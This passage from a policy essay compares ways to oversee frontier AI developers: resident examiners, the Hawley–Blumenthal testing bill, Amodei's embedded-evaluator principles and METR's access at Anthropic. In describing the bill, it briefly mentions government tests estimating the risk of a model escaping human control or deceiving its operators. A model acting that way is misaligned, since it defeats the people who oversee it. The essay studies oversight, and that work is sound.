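The last row is less favourable to government than one might expect because bank examination reports are confidential. Outsiders could not see what examiners had told Washington Mutual until after it failed. An Illinois audit will produce a redacted report every year, and a law could require resident examiners to publish one too.

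Expertise is the best argument for private auditors. Ordinary US civil service pay was capped at a little under $200,000 in 2025, a fraction of what frontier developers offer senior researchers. Bank regulators avoid part of this problem because Congress lets them set their own pay scales and charge banks for supervision. Some experts will also accept less money for public work. One person who worked on the Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, though another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI.

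A law can assign examination and decision-making to different people. A regulator could select and pay private specialists, keep the power to act, and post a few officials at each company to notice when the specialists are needed. The AI Act already allows something like the use of specialists, since the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. The combined arrangement seems better than any one column of the table, provided that the regulator has enough technical staff to understand what the specialists tell it. The FAA's experience suggests that a regulator can easily lose that expertise.

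### What government AI bodies could do now

The existing government AI testing bodies are small compared with established regulators. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the US body now called CAISI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had about £66 million a year in 2025, though both amounts may have changed. The OCC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each have budgets of around $1 billion and thousands of staff.

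The American and British bodies have tested models, mostly by agreement with developers, but they are not set up to follow a company's decisions from day to day. The EU's AI Office has legal powers they lack, but the experts who chaired the drafting of its code warned that it had too few staff.

A resident programme for frontier developers would be far smaller than one for banks. Six examiners at each of six companies, plus 36 specialists at headquarters, would make a staff of 72. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $36 million a year, which is less than five hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Fees on developers could easily cover that. It would be harder to find 72 people who understand frontier models, do not own shares in the companies and want the job.

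### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed direct federal evaluation in September 2025. Hawley argues in his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that AI's risks are growing "unchecked and underreported".

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. The department is a natural choice because its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and already have secure computers and scientists with security clearances. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, regardless of revenue. Developers would have to provide what the programme needed on request, which could include code, training data and the model's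 weights (its parameters).

Officials would attack each model as skilled criminals might and estimate how likely it is to cause an incident, such as the model escaping human control or deceiving its operators. They would use independent third parties where feasible. The developer would get a formal report, but the bill does not require anyone to publish it.

A developer that refused to take part could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. That minimum equals the maximum for most violations under the FRONTIER Act. But the ban depends only on participation, so a developer that cooperated fully could receive a report that its model was dangerous and release it the next day without breaking this law. The ban also covers only release outside the company, so a developer could use a model internally without first complying.

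The bill would therefore gather evidence more than it would control developers, which is roughly what its sponsors intended. Within 360 days the department would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and it would update that plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its options for dealing with superintelligence could include nationalisation, which is more drastic than anything in the other bills.

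The proposal would leave a large gap if it replaced audits, because the department would test models without checking whether a company followed its own safety framework. It also provides no funding. Collecting the weights of every frontier model in one department would create a very attractive target for spies, so officials should normally test models on the developer's own computers.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

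### Amodei's plan

Amodei first proposed evaluators inside companies in September 2026. They would check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, made this one of five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

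- Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Embedded evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls.
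- A speed limit would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give as 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle allows either officials or licensed firms to do the review, but it specifies who decides whether a model can be released. This is a large change from Illinois, where nobody can use the audit to stop a release.

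The main argument for embedded evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late to catch some failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught failures like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain because it is preparing to do this work, but the point is a good one. Many risks also depend on controls that testing the model alone will not reveal, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of the model.

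Anthropic has started a voluntary form of outside review. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since six informed outsiders who publish are better than none. But the comparison with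 bank supervisors fails on the most important point, because a bank cannot end its own supervision. A law could fix that by guaranteeing access, but it would not fix the social ties, which the New York Fed's examiners also developed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. In a passage quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models".

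Fixed costs do put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A $1 million audit would cost a developer that just met the Illinois threshold 0.2 percent of its annual revenue, but would cost Anthropic a far smaller share. A dozen evaluators at $500,000 each would cost the smaller company 1.2 percent. The disadvantage is modest compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and fees that rise with revenue would remove most of it.

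Sacks's point about small custom models is weaker, because Amodei's principles concern frontier models, and thresholds like those in Illinois would exempt nearly every firm that adapts a model for its own use. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. If lawmakers lowered the thresholds in response, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

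Amodei's positions on lawsuits and state laws count somewhat against the charge. A company seeking protection would want a shield from lawsuits and a federal law that overrides stricter state ones. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him rejecting such a shield and arguing that federal rules should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz agrees with him on both, but considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate".

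A subtler kind of capture is still possible. Anthropic and its rivals employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models, so they will probably have a large say in what counts as a good test, whatever their motives. Karpf (2026), objecting from the opposite side to Sacks, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company winning the race should not set its pace. The best protection against such capture is a regulator with its own experts. That regulator would need public money or fees, and Sacks's approach would not provide one.

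In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks holds developers responsible for safety and says of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic". Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September. Its voluntary terms are internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, it will have to decide who may examine the companies and who acts on the findings.
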